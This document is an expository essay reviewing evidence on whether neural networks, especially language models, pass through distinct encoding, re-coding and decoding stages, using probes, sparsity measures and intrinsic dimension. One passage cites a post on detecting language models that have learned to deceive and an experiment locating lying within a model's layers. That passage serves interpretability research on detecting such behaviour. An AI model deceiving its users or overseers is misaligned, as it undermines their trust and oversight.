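# Whether deep neural networks encode, re-code and decode information in distinct stages

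## What does it mean to say that a network encodes, re-codes and decodes?

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form a vector. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody designs the intermediate vectors, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the layers in between are doing.

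In one common account, a network's early layers encode the input into an internal code, its middle layers re-code this into another internal code, and its late layers decode the result into the format that the output needs. Neuroscientists described the senses in a similar way long before anyone trained a deep network (Horace Barlow wrote about the recoding of sensory messages around 1960), and the account is now close to folklore among people who study language models. If it were true, researchers looking for where a model computes an answer would know roughly which layers to examine. But people mean different things by it, and some versions are much easier to support than others.

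### The parts of a language model, and the tools for looking inside

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding step looks up a vector for each token in a table. Every position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update, which it adds back to the vector. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other positions, while the other part, the MLP or feedforward block, works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output step called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network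 again.

Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, so information the second layer wrote may still be there at the thirtieth. This makes stages less obvious than they would be on a factory line.

To make sense of a vector, researchers try to split it into features, which are components that can be understood separately. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares them to the variables in a computer program. In the simplest case, each neuron (a single unit in a layer) would represent one feature, but often a neuron responds to several different things. The paper mentions one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does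 little harm as long as few features are active at once. The paper treats superposition as a hypothesis with moderate evidence.

Researchers use several tools to compare layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations to test whether it can identify some property from them, such as the language of the text. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer to show which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Both methods leave the network unchanged, whereas in ablation the researcher removes or zeroes part of it to see what stops working. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) describes ablating a whole layer, while the residual stream carries the running vector past the gap. A related test swaps two neighbouring layers.

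"Decode" has other uses in this field that don't refer to the late layers or imply anything about what each layer does. "Decoder-only" describes a type of transformer architecture, and "greedy decoding", which the explainer *Understanding LLMs* uses in its usual sense, means always picking the most probable next token.

### One prompt in three stages

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) gives an unusually plain version of the three-step account. It divides a language model into conceptualization, reasoning and textualization layers, and uses the prompt "What is the capital of France?" as an example.

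At the start, the vector for "capital" is the entry from the embedding table, which is the same whether the text is about cities, money or capital letters. In the conceptualization layers, attention adds information from the neighbouring words, and by the end of this stage the vector at the last position of the prompt represents something like a request for a particular city. The reasoning layers then derive the answer, which on this account is at first a concept not tied to any language. The textualization layers turn it into the token "Paris", or into the Chinese name if the user asked in Chinese.

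Shao and colleagues drew this as a hypothesis, and also took measurements on two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They fed each model the same question in two languages and, at each layer, computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors at the last position, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity rose in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell near the output. For two different questions in the same language, it fell and then rose again. This is what one would expect if the middle layers deal with content and the last ones with wording. It is weaker evidence that the middle layers reason, because two vectors can be similar across languages once the model has identified the shared topic, before it has computed anything about it.

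### Where the claim comes from

In interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, an important source for the three steps is a paper by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, which was mainly about making neurons easier for people to understand. They replaced the usual activation function in the MLP blocks with one they named the softmax linear unit, SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), followed by an extra normalization step. In SoLU, large values suppress small ones, so the vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). This suppression pushes the network towards giving a feature its own neuron.

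In these models, the researchers found that neurons at different depths seemed to have different roles. Many early neurons put words back together from their tokens. One fired on "ing" when it followed "Trend". Three others fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but not on the English verb. The middle layers had more abstract neurons, such as one that fired on a number only if the number counted people. Late neurons often did the reverse of the early ones, turning words back into tokens. One in the last layer fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag" as the next token, so that the model could write "stragglers" one token at a time. Elhage and colleagues summed this up by saying that early layers "de-tokenize", middle layers handle abstract concepts, and late layers "re-tokenize".

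The paper contains a careful experiment, but it measured how understandable neurons looked and did not test whether what they do changes with depth. Evaluators, who were some of the authors, looked at 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about twenty snippets of text on which it fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. Among models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in ordinary ones to about 60% in SoLU ones. In the largest models, which had 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

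The pattern across depth came from the exploration of models with 16 to 64 layers, which the authors say they did not try to make rigorous or systematic. An unsystematic search can't establish how common each kind of neuron is at a given depth, or where one kind gives way to the next. A later note on the paper also acknowledges that strong firings show only what a neuron does when it fires strongly, and the authors suspected that many features were hiding in the small activations, which the normalization step scales back up. The neurons they describe are therefore the ones that are easy to interpret. Features that the network spreads over many neurons might or might not follow the same layout. The paper calls the whole picture "very preliminary", which seems right.

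A looser version of the claim soon circulated without the caveat. Dearnaley (2023) used it in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, a post on how to catch a language model that has learned to deceive. A commenter quoted his claim that roughly the first half of the layers understand the context and the second half work out what to say and turn it into tokens, and asked, "How do we know this?" Dearnaley replied that the idea of a first half that encodes and a second half that decodes was fairly widespread, but that he could not find where he had read it. The closest source he found was the SoLU paper, "which is not quite the same thing". The post now describes three phases instead of two halves.

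The exchange matters because Dearnaley had used the layout to guess where the circuitry for deceit should be, around the midpoint or later. When another commenter pointed him to an experiment on lying, he read it as placing the lie just under a third of the way up the network, well before the point he had proposed.

### Three strengths of the claim

In its weakest sense, the claim means only that representations differ with depth, which hardly anyone would dispute. Every layer adds something to the residual stream, so even a network with random weights would show some difference between its fifth layer and its twentieth.

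A stronger claim is that different networks go through the same changes in the same order, which is an empirical claim that could easily have been false. Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* gives a small example. It used 128 linear probes across four language models, with a separate set for each, to find the depth at which a probe could tell what kind of task a prompt contained. The 215 prompts came from 16 categories. Probes could identify some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others, and the broad organization was similar in all four models. The late layers were less alike. In Mistral-7B, for instance, probe accuracy dropped towards the end. A shared order does not show that there are boundaries between stages, because changes can happen in the same order and still be gradual.

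The strongest claim is that networks have bounded stages with separate functions. A stage here is a run of adjacent layers that share a function and differ measurably from the layers before and after, which is more than a single graph can establish. The SoLU findings are often taken as support for this claim, but they are at most a hint of a shared order in one family of models from one company. Later work is more explicit. For example, Lad and colleagues hypothesize that language models have four stages.

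Someone who looks for a boundary in a curve will nearly always find one. Shao and colleagues end their conceptualization stage at the inflection point of the cross-language similarity curve, where it starts bending the other way. A smooth S-shaped curve has such a point too. They also mark off a run of "idle" reasoning layers wherever neighbouring layers have a similarity above 0.94, a threshold they chose after looking at the data. These rules are sensible for deciding which layers to fine-tune, which is the paper's purpose, but they would produce boundaries even in a network that changed gradually.

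A proposed boundary between stages is more convincing when several independent measures change at the same depth, such as the share of active neurons, the number of dimensions in use and the accuracy of probes. The boundary should also recur in other models, at a similar relative depth or at least in the same place in the sequence of stages. Otherwise, it may be an accident of one training run. Interventions should also have different effects on either side of the boundary. For example, if layers 10 and 11 belong to different stages, deleting one should do a different kind of damage from deleting the other.

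Results from interventions also need careful interpretation. Shao and colleagues stored one block of layers at a time in low precision and measured how far accuracy fell. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, Llama scored 42.4% when they degraded the active reasoning layers and between 44.0% and 45.0% when they degraded any other block. That difference is small, given that scores varied by 1.5 to 2 points between runs. The active reasoning block also had eighteen layers and the conceptualization block only two, so one would expect degrading it to do more damage whatever its function. A model might also be fragile at its first and last layers without having any stages in between, because the first has to work with raw embeddings and the last has to feed the unembedding.

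### What a researcher can decode and what the network decodes

A deeper reason for requiring interventions is that a classifier may decode information that the network doesn't use. Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. They also train linear classifiers, on recordings from a brain region, and speak of decoding when the classifier succeeds. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that such a success shows that the region contains the information in a format the decoder can exploit. If the decoder is linear, a downstream neuron with access to enough of the region could read out the same information, but the decoder's success doesn't show whether any neuron does. In their words, decoding reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation".

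A successful decoder is easy to over-interpret. Suppose a linear decoder can distinguish, from brain activity, whether a person saw a particular photograph of a cat or a particular photograph of a dog. It would also work on recordings from the retina, because any two distinct images produce distinct patterns there. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, the experimenter has to train the decoder on some animals and test it on others. Probes on a language model need the same kind of test. A probe that decodes "Paris" from layer 12 on its training prompts may only have learned to recognise those prompts. If it decodes the right capital for countries that were not in its training set, the layer holds the answer in a usable form. Even then, the later layers may not use that copy of the answer and may compute it another way. To find out, someone has to change layer 12 and see whether the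 output changes with it.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas also warn that whether a step encodes or decodes is "in the eye of the beholder". For a researcher who studies a region X, everything that leads up to X is the encoder and everything after it is the decoder. If the researcher studies the next region instead, a step that was part of the decoder becomes part of the encoder. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that the split can miss some of the information flow, since brain regions do not form a simple chain. A transformer does not either, because of its residual stream. The dependence on the researcher's focus counts heavily against the two-halves version of the claim. One can cut any network in the middle and call the parts encoder and decoder, because the names only indicate which side of the cut a layer is on. The three-step account avoids this objection only if "decode" means something that an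 experiment could fail to find, such as a change from a format shared between languages to one tied to the next token.

The main rival to bounded stages is iterative refinement, the view that every layer makes a small improvement to the same running estimate. It fits the design of the residual stream well, and it is compatible with the two weaker claims, because an estimate that improves step by step also differs with depth and may improve in the same order in every model. The two views differ on whether there are boundaries between stages. If layers only refine the estimate, there is no reason to expect the various measures to change direction at the same depth, and deleting one middle layer should have about the same effect as deleting the next.

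## Does the share of active neurons change in stages?

If early layers build one kind of code and middle layers another, the share of neurons that respond to an input might change where the code changes. This is easy to check by counting the active neurons in each layer. Researchers have done this for many networks and found different patterns, partly because the networks differ and partly because the researchers count different things.

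### Two ways to measure sparsity

A layer is sparse for a given input if few of its units respond strongly. The simplest measure of this is the fraction of units whose activation exceeds a threshold. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so zero is a natural threshold in networks that use it. In other networks, researchers have to choose a threshold, and their choice can change the result. For example, if four units have activations of (4, 1, 0, 0), half of them are active at a threshold of 0 but only a quarter at a threshold of 2.

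The Treves–Rolls index, which neuroscientists use on recordings from visual cortex, needs no threshold. It is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses:

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

For the responses (4, 0, 0, 0), the squared mean is 1 and the mean of the squares is 16/4 = 4, so the index is 0.25. For (1, 1, 1, 1), both are 1, so the index is 1. When all active units respond equally strongly, the index equals the fraction of units that are active, so a low value means a sparse response.

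Either measure can describe many units responding to one input, or one unit responding to many inputs. Suppose that 3% of a layer's neurons are active for the average token. That average is consistent with two very different codes, one in which the same 3% of neurons are active for every token, and one in which every neuron is active for 3% of tokens.

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons in each MLP block. They counted how many neurons were active for a single token and how many were active for at least one of the 8,192 tokens in a batch.

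| Layer | Active for an average token | Active at least once in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Second | 6.8% | 79.3% |
| Third | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| Fourth | 6.4% | 73.0% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 86.1% |
| Sixth | 3.0% | 95.6% |

Measured per token, the last two layers are the sparsest. Over the whole batch, however, they use nearly all their neurons, because different tokens activate different ones, while the first layer keeps using the same eighth or so. Which layers are sparsest therefore depends on whether activity is measured per token or per batch. The unused neurons in the first layer became inactive through training, since 97% of them were active in the first batch. At a lower learning rate, more of the first layer stayed in use (37%), although it was still the least used layer at all four rates that Wild and Anderson tried.

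### Image classifiers grow sparser with depth

Liu, Zhen and Liu (2020), in *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied AlexNet and VGG11, two early networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Both begin with convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and end with three fully connected layers. For each category, they averaged every unit's response over all the images, standardized it against the unit's responses to other categories, and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. They then computed (1 − a)/(1 − 1/N), where a is the Treves–Rolls index and N is the number of units. This measure is 0 when all units respond equally and 1 when only one responds.

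Sparsity tended to rise with depth. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between a layer's position and its sparsity index, was 0.40 in AlexNet and 0.36 in VGG11, and the trend held on a second set of images. But the rise was far from steady. The first layer was slightly sparser than its neighbours, and the largest rise came at the last convolutional layer, with another peak at the second fully connected layer.

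Liu and colleagues ran two controls. When they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the architecture but destroys what the network has learned, sparsity fell with depth (tau of −0.53 and −0.82). It also fell when they kept the weights and removed ReLU (−0.21 and −0.32). So neither stacking layers alone nor learned weights without ReLU produces the rise in sparsity. The second control is less conclusive, because weights learned with ReLU may work badly without it. A network trained without ReLU from the start might behave differently.

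The researchers also report a "similar result" when they first take the absolute values of the activations, but those correlations are negative, at −0.44 and −0.52. Unless they scored that version in the opposite direction, the trend depends on how they prepared the data.

The jump at the last convolutional layer looks like a boundary between stages. It occurs there in both AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and VGG11, which has eight, just before the fully connected layers begin. But the networks' designers chose where to change the layer type, so the jump is little evidence of whether a network made of identical layers, like a transformer, would divide into stages on its own.

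### An active neuron may contribute nothing

A unit can respond strongly to an image without affecting the answer. Suppose four units respond with (2, 2, 2, 2), and the output increases one-for-one with the first unit's response but does not depend on the other three. The activations are as dense as they can be, with an index of 1, but the contributions to the output are (2, 0, 0, 0), with an index of 0.25. A contribution can also be negative, when an active unit counts as evidence against the answer, and the activation alone does not show this.

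Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured contributions directly with a method called CODEC. It multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the output, which is how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. They averaged the gradient over ten steps to reduce noise and added up the contributions within each channel, a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which runs from 0 when all channels contribute equally to 1 when only one does. For non-negative values, the index equals (1 − √a)/(1 − 1/√N), so it orders layers of equal width exactly as the Treves–Rolls index does.

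In ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, contributions across 50,000 images were sparser than activations at every layer examined, and became sparser with depth. Part of this may be built into the measure, which uses the score of only the network's top-ranked category as the output. Channels in late layers are close to that score and many may have little to do with it, whereas an edge detector near the input can affect almost any category by some route. Running CODEC on a network with shuffled weights would help show how much of the trend comes from learning.

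An intervention gave a better hint of a boundary. Melander and colleagues removed the channels that CODEC had linked to a category and checked whether the network could still recognize it. Between the sixth and seventh blocks, the removals became sharply more effective at disrupting recognition. The researchers suggest this may reflect a change in how the network represents meaning. Claims about stages need this kind of evidence, but this result comes from one network.

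### The history in language models: lazy, dead and n-gram neurons

The language results begin with models that used ReLU, which makes an inactive neuron's output exactly zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured T5, a language model with separate encoder and decoder stacks, and ViT, an image transformer. Before training, about half the neurons in the MLP blocks were active for a given input. After training, the average in T5-Base was 2.7%, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% by layer. Most of the neurons that were inactive for one input still fired for others. In the first encoder layer, every neuron fired at least once in about 410,000 tokens, but 93.5% of them fired less than a tenth of the time.

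The first few and last few layers tended to be denser than the middle. Two details count against reading this pattern as encode, re-code and decode. First, it appeared in T5's encoder as well as its decoder, and the end of the encoder does not produce words. Second, Li and colleagues trained ViT models on random labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn about the categories, and fewer than 10% of neurons were still active in any layer. Low activity alone is therefore evidently not a sign of useful processing. How the share of active neurons varies across layers may be more informative, since it changed with the labels: the early layers were sparser and the late ones denser than with real labels.

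Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in the first half of the network were dead, meaning they did not fire once across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% were dead. The second half had essentially none. The layers with the most dead neurons were also those where the other neurons fired most rarely, so in OPT sparsity across units coincides with sparsity across inputs.

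Many of the living neurons in the first half were token detectors, which fire on one token or a few variants of it, such as "weather" with and without a capital. The largest model had 5,351 of them. Other neurons responded to n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Voita and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the token detectors write to the residual stream in a way that pushes the representation away from the token that triggered them. The "weather" neuron, for example, raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers that of "weather" itself. This is one way a network can move from encoding the current token towards encoding what comes next.

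The detectors in each layer mostly covered different tokens from those in the layers below. In the largest model, no layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together covered over 10,000. Within a stage, one would expect adjacent layers to divide up one job in roughly this way.

The end of this stage is less clear. Voita and colleagues put the change in sparsity at the midpoint of the network, but in discussing neurons that track a token's position in the text, they place a change after the first third and describe that third as the sparse part. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception because it has no dead neurons. Unlike the rest of the family, it applies its normalization step after each attention and MLP block. If moving a normalization step can remove the pattern, language modelling itself doesn't require it.

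Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used "sparse" in another sense. They trained linear probes that could read only a few neurons, and asked how many a probe needs to detect a feature. In the Pythia models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, early neurons often responded to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security", but the sum of three separated it almost perfectly from the other phrases tested. They inferred from the sizes of the weights and biases that the first quarter of the layers relies on superposition far more than the rest. The middle layers had neurons that seemed to represent one broad property, such as the text being in French. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

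Both studies find that early layers detect words and short phrases, which matches the "de-tokenizing" neurons that Elhage and colleagues described. But in large OPT models many tokens have their own neuron, while Pythia represents compound words with combinations of shared neurons. This may be because there are far more possible phrases than tokens, or because Pythia does not use ReLU. Either way, a layer can have few active neurons for each token and still need several neurons to represent a single feature.

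### Gated models have no natural threshold

Most current language models use a gated block instead of the ReLU block. *Prox* (2026) gives the usual form, SwiGLU, and lists Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among the models that use it. The block computes two vectors from its input, passes one through the function SiLU, and multiplies the two unit by unit. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)), which shrinks negative inputs but doesn't set them to 0 as ReLU does. An input of −5, for example, becomes about −0.03. Nearly every neuron is therefore slightly active all the time, so the share counted as "active" depends on the cut-off.

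In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the largest activations in a vector until these account for a fraction p of its total size, and set the rest to zero. For activations of (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5), which sum to 6, a p of 0.6 keeps only the first and makes the vector 75% sparse. A p of 0.8 gives 50% sparsity, and a p of 0.9 gives 25%. They choose the cut-off by finding the highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99% of its performance, which they call critical sparsity.

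This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but the result now depends on the task. In LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in masked words over several rounds, critical sparsity under one of their settings was about 51% on one benchmark and 83% on another. On a programming task, they found that LLaDA's early and late layers were slightly sparser than its middle ones, the reverse of what Li and colleagues saw in T5. Average sparsity stayed fairly level from layer to layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 128 small MLP blocks, called experts, and uses 8 of them for each token. The analysis covers sparsity inside the experts. If it also counted the unused experts, at most about 6% of the neurons in any layer could be active for a given token.

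Exact zeros still occur when developers choose designs that produce them. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of MLP activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a model that uses the square of ReLU. *Stochastic activations* (2025) describes a way to train models so that they can later run with ReLU, which makes their activations highly sparse, whereas SiLU leaves them dense. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) put ReLU in the gate and added a penalty on the size of the activations. More than 99% of the activations became zero, with a negligible effect on performance. If developers can change the share of active neurons this much with little effect on performance, that share is weak evidence of what the layers do.

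### Why sparse autoencoders do not settle the question

Neurons often respond to several things at once, so one might count active features instead. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Its training typically minimizes the reconstruction error plus λ times the total activity of the features, so a higher λ leaves fewer features active. Other versions use a threshold or fix the number of active features. The count therefore depends partly on choices made by whoever trained the autoencoder.

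Using the same penalty coefficient λ at every layer doesn't make the counts of active features comparable. If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's but otherwise identical, the squared reconstruction error is a hundred times larger and the penalty only ten times larger. The penalty is then a tenth as large relative to the error, so more features will tend to stay active, which a researcher could mistake for a denser code.

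The contrast between dense neurons and sparse features may be partly an artefact of how it was measured. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". Earlier comparisons had counted units in the output of the MLP block. Counting the neurons inside the block gave sets about a hundred times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's contribution as well, around 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, which is about as sparse as the autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also point out that autoencoders only approximate the original activations, leaving some of the model's computation in an error term that nobody can interpret.

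### No single profile recurs across model families

Sparsity rises towards the output in AlexNet and VGG11, peaks in the middle of T5 and ViT, and is confined to the first half of most OPT models. It is nearly flat in one recent gated model and dips slightly in the middle of another. Some of these differences arise because sparsity was measured in different ways, but T5 and OPT differ even though both use ReLU and the researchers counted zeros in both. If networks do go through a general sequence of stages, it does not produce the same pattern in the share of active neurons across models.

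OPT comes closest to having a real boundary between stages, since its dead neurons, rarely firing neurons and token detectors are all concentrated in the same part of the network. The kind of input that early neurons respond to carries over best to other models, and identifying it requires examining what makes those neurons fire.

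## Does the number of dimensions in use rise and fall with depth?

The share of active neurons measures how many units respond, but not how many independent ways their responses can vary. If a thousand neurons respond to every image but always rise and fall in proportion, the layer is dense, yet all its activation vectors lie on one line and a single number distinguishes them. Counting the dimensions a layer uses therefore gives a separate check on the idea of stages. A network that unpacks its input, condenses it and then expands the result into an output should use more dimensions at some depths than at others.

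Most researchers who have looked found that the number of dimensions in use rises and falls with depth. But some report a peak in the middle layers and others a valley, in a few cases in the same model. Much of this difference seems to come from how they count dimensions.

### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to describe how they vary locally. It is 1 for points along a wire, even if the wire twists through space, and 2 for points on a crumpled sheet of paper.

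A common way to estimate the number of dimensions in use is the two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN), which *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced. It relies on how quickly the number of points around any one point grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of points on a line, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, then, a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than its nearest. In d dimensions, the probability that the second-nearest neighbour is more than m times as far away as the nearest is m^(−d). For m = 2, that probability is one half on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

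Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, give the likelihood of a set of N observed ratios. The dimension that maximizes it is the number of points divided by the sum of the log ratios:

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Suppose three points have ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1. Their natural logarithms are about 0.182, 0.405 and 0.095, which sum to 0.683, so the estimate is 3/0.683, or about 4.4. Three points are far too few for a reliable estimate, since removing the one whose ratio is 1.5 raises it to 7.2.

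TwoNN needs only the distances between points, so researchers can use it on layers of any width, and even on recordings from rat visual cortex, as in *Prune and distill* (2022). Using just two neighbours keeps the region around each point small, which limits the effect of curvature and uneven density. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN as a top performer among estimators that treat the data as flat around each point. However, noise can raise the estimate at short distances, just as a slightly fuzzy wire looks three-dimensional from close up. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, for example by comparing the distance to the fourth with the distance to the second. The resulting estimator, Gride, lets researchers look for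 a range of distances over which the estimated dimension stays stable.

### Counting dimensions from variances

A different approach looks at the whole set of vectors at once. One finds the perpendicular directions along which the set varies and measures the variance λ along each. The participation ratio is then

PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Ten directions with a variance of 1 each have a participation ratio of 10²/10 = 10. The participation ratio is the Treves–Rolls index, applied to variances instead of responses, multiplied by the number of directions.

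Matrix entropy also depends on how the total is divided among directions. If p is the share along a given direction, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all directions. It is 0 when everything lies along one direction and ln 10, about 2.3, when ten directions have equal shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it to a count of directions. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) defines a family of these entropies, and the same conversion applied to the second-order member gives the participation ratio. However, Skean and colleagues use the raw vectors rather than variances around the mean, so a large offset shared by all the vectors lowers the entropy even though it adds no variation.

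Local and global counts disagree whenever the data lie on a curved shape. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but their participation ratio is 2 because they vary equally along two directions. In real networks the gap can be much larger. For the last hidden layer of the image classifier VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues estimated about 18 dimensions with TwoNN, but needed about 200 directions to cover 90% of the variance. The variance-based count also changed across layers in much the same way whether the network was trained or had random weights. The TwoNN estimate was flat across layers with random weights and peaked only in the trained network, so the peak reflects something the network has learned.

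### Image classifiers expand and then contract

The peak in VGG-16 was typical. Ansuini and colleagues examined fourteen image classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, using 500 photographs from each of seven categories. In the VGG and ResNet models, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at 20–40% of the way through the network, then fell steadily to around ten at the output. When they plotted the estimates against relative depth, the curves nearly coincided, even though these models ranged from 11 to 152 layers. AlexNet and a small network for reading handwritten digits fitted the pattern less well.

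The contraction is related to how well a network generalizes. In the last hidden layer, the estimated dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet and had a correlation of 0.94 with the networks' error on new images. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, kept a high dimension in that layer.

Still, classification almost requires some fall in the number of dimensions. Photographs vary in many ways, such as lighting, background and pose, but a classifier with 1,000 categories needs only about ten yes-or-no distinctions to separate them, since 2^10 is 1,024. A fall towards ten shows that the network discards information the task doesn't require. The fall is hard to interpret as a separate decoding stage, especially because it is gradual from the peak to the output.

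### Transformers that rebuild their input contract in the middle

A model whose output is the same kind of data as its input can't keep its representations compressed until the end. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied two such families. ESM-2 fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and iGPT predicts the next pixel of an image. They averaged the token vectors within each sequence, then applied TwoNN to the averages.

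In ESM-2, the dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 in models of increasing size. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half the layers, before climbing back towards its value at the input. In the iGPT models, the dimension also peaked early, reaching 32 in the largest, and fell to about 22 at 40% of the depth. The two larger models then had a second, shallower peak near the end.

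Valeriani and colleagues next examined where the vectors reflected meaning. For proteins, they checked whether a sequence's ten nearest neighbours included distant relatives, which share an ancestor and a structure but have very different sequences. The score was about 0.8 on the low plateau and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, neighbours were most likely to show the same kind of object about 40% of the way through the network, where the dimension of the larger models was lowest. The researchers compare these models to autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a narrow layer and then rebuild it. Of all the measurements of dimension, these come closest to showing encoding, re-coding and decoding.

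The share of nearest neighbours that a protein kept from one layer to the next changed along with the dimension. It was only about half in the first 40% of ESM-2's layers, but over 90% on the plateau of the larger models. The boundary is less clear in iGPT, where the change in neighbours was more gradual. Both measures come from nearest-neighbour distances, so they are not fully independent, but they need not change together. The parts of the dimension profile also developed at different times in training. In the ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters, the early peak had formed by 10,000 steps, and the plateau dropped to its low values mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps.

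The results for language fit this pattern less neatly. In a preliminary analysis of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, Valeriani and colleagues found that the number of dimensions in use had three peaks and two minima across the layers. Sentences with the same sentiment were closest together at the first minimum, as the protein and image results would suggest, but the researchers could not yet explain the later part of the curve.

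### Five language models peak in the early or middle layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied this question in five 32-layer models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. They gave each model 20-token passages from books, web text and Wikipedia, kept only the last token's vector, and applied Gride to groups of 10,000 such vectors. They chose the last token because only its vector can contain information about the whole passage.

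In four of the models, the dimension began rising around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak followed near the output. It was smaller than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high. The estimated dimensions were in the tens, although the vectors had 4,096 components.

Two controls connect the peak to language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the texts, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low across all layers. In Pythia, which has published training checkpoints, the peak was absent at the start of training and grew as the model learned.

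The peak also came earlier in models that were better at predicting text. The rank correlation between its onset and average surprisal, a measure of prediction error, was 0.65. A higher peak also went with lower surprisal, but that correlation (−0.46) could easily be chance. Even the first correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because its data points combine only five models with three collections of text, and one unusual model such as OPT could account for much of the trend. The onset also depends on how the peak is defined. Cheng and colleagues ended each peak at the inflection point after the maximum, and began it at the last earlier layer with at least that value.

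The evidence about function is more varied. Around the start of the peak, small classifiers trained on each layer became worse at recovering a sentence's length and which words it contained. During the peak, they reached roughly their best accuracy at detecting swapped words, or a word that made the sentence incoherent, and mostly kept it afterwards. The accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity levelled off in the same layers. Passages that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, and the neighbourhoods at the peak were similar across models. Several measures therefore change together here, as a boundary between stages requires. OPT is a useful case because its peak and the change in classifier accuracy both came late. OPT's peak also began just after the midpoint of the network, where Voita and colleagues had found that dead neurons and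 token detectors gave way to more active layers.

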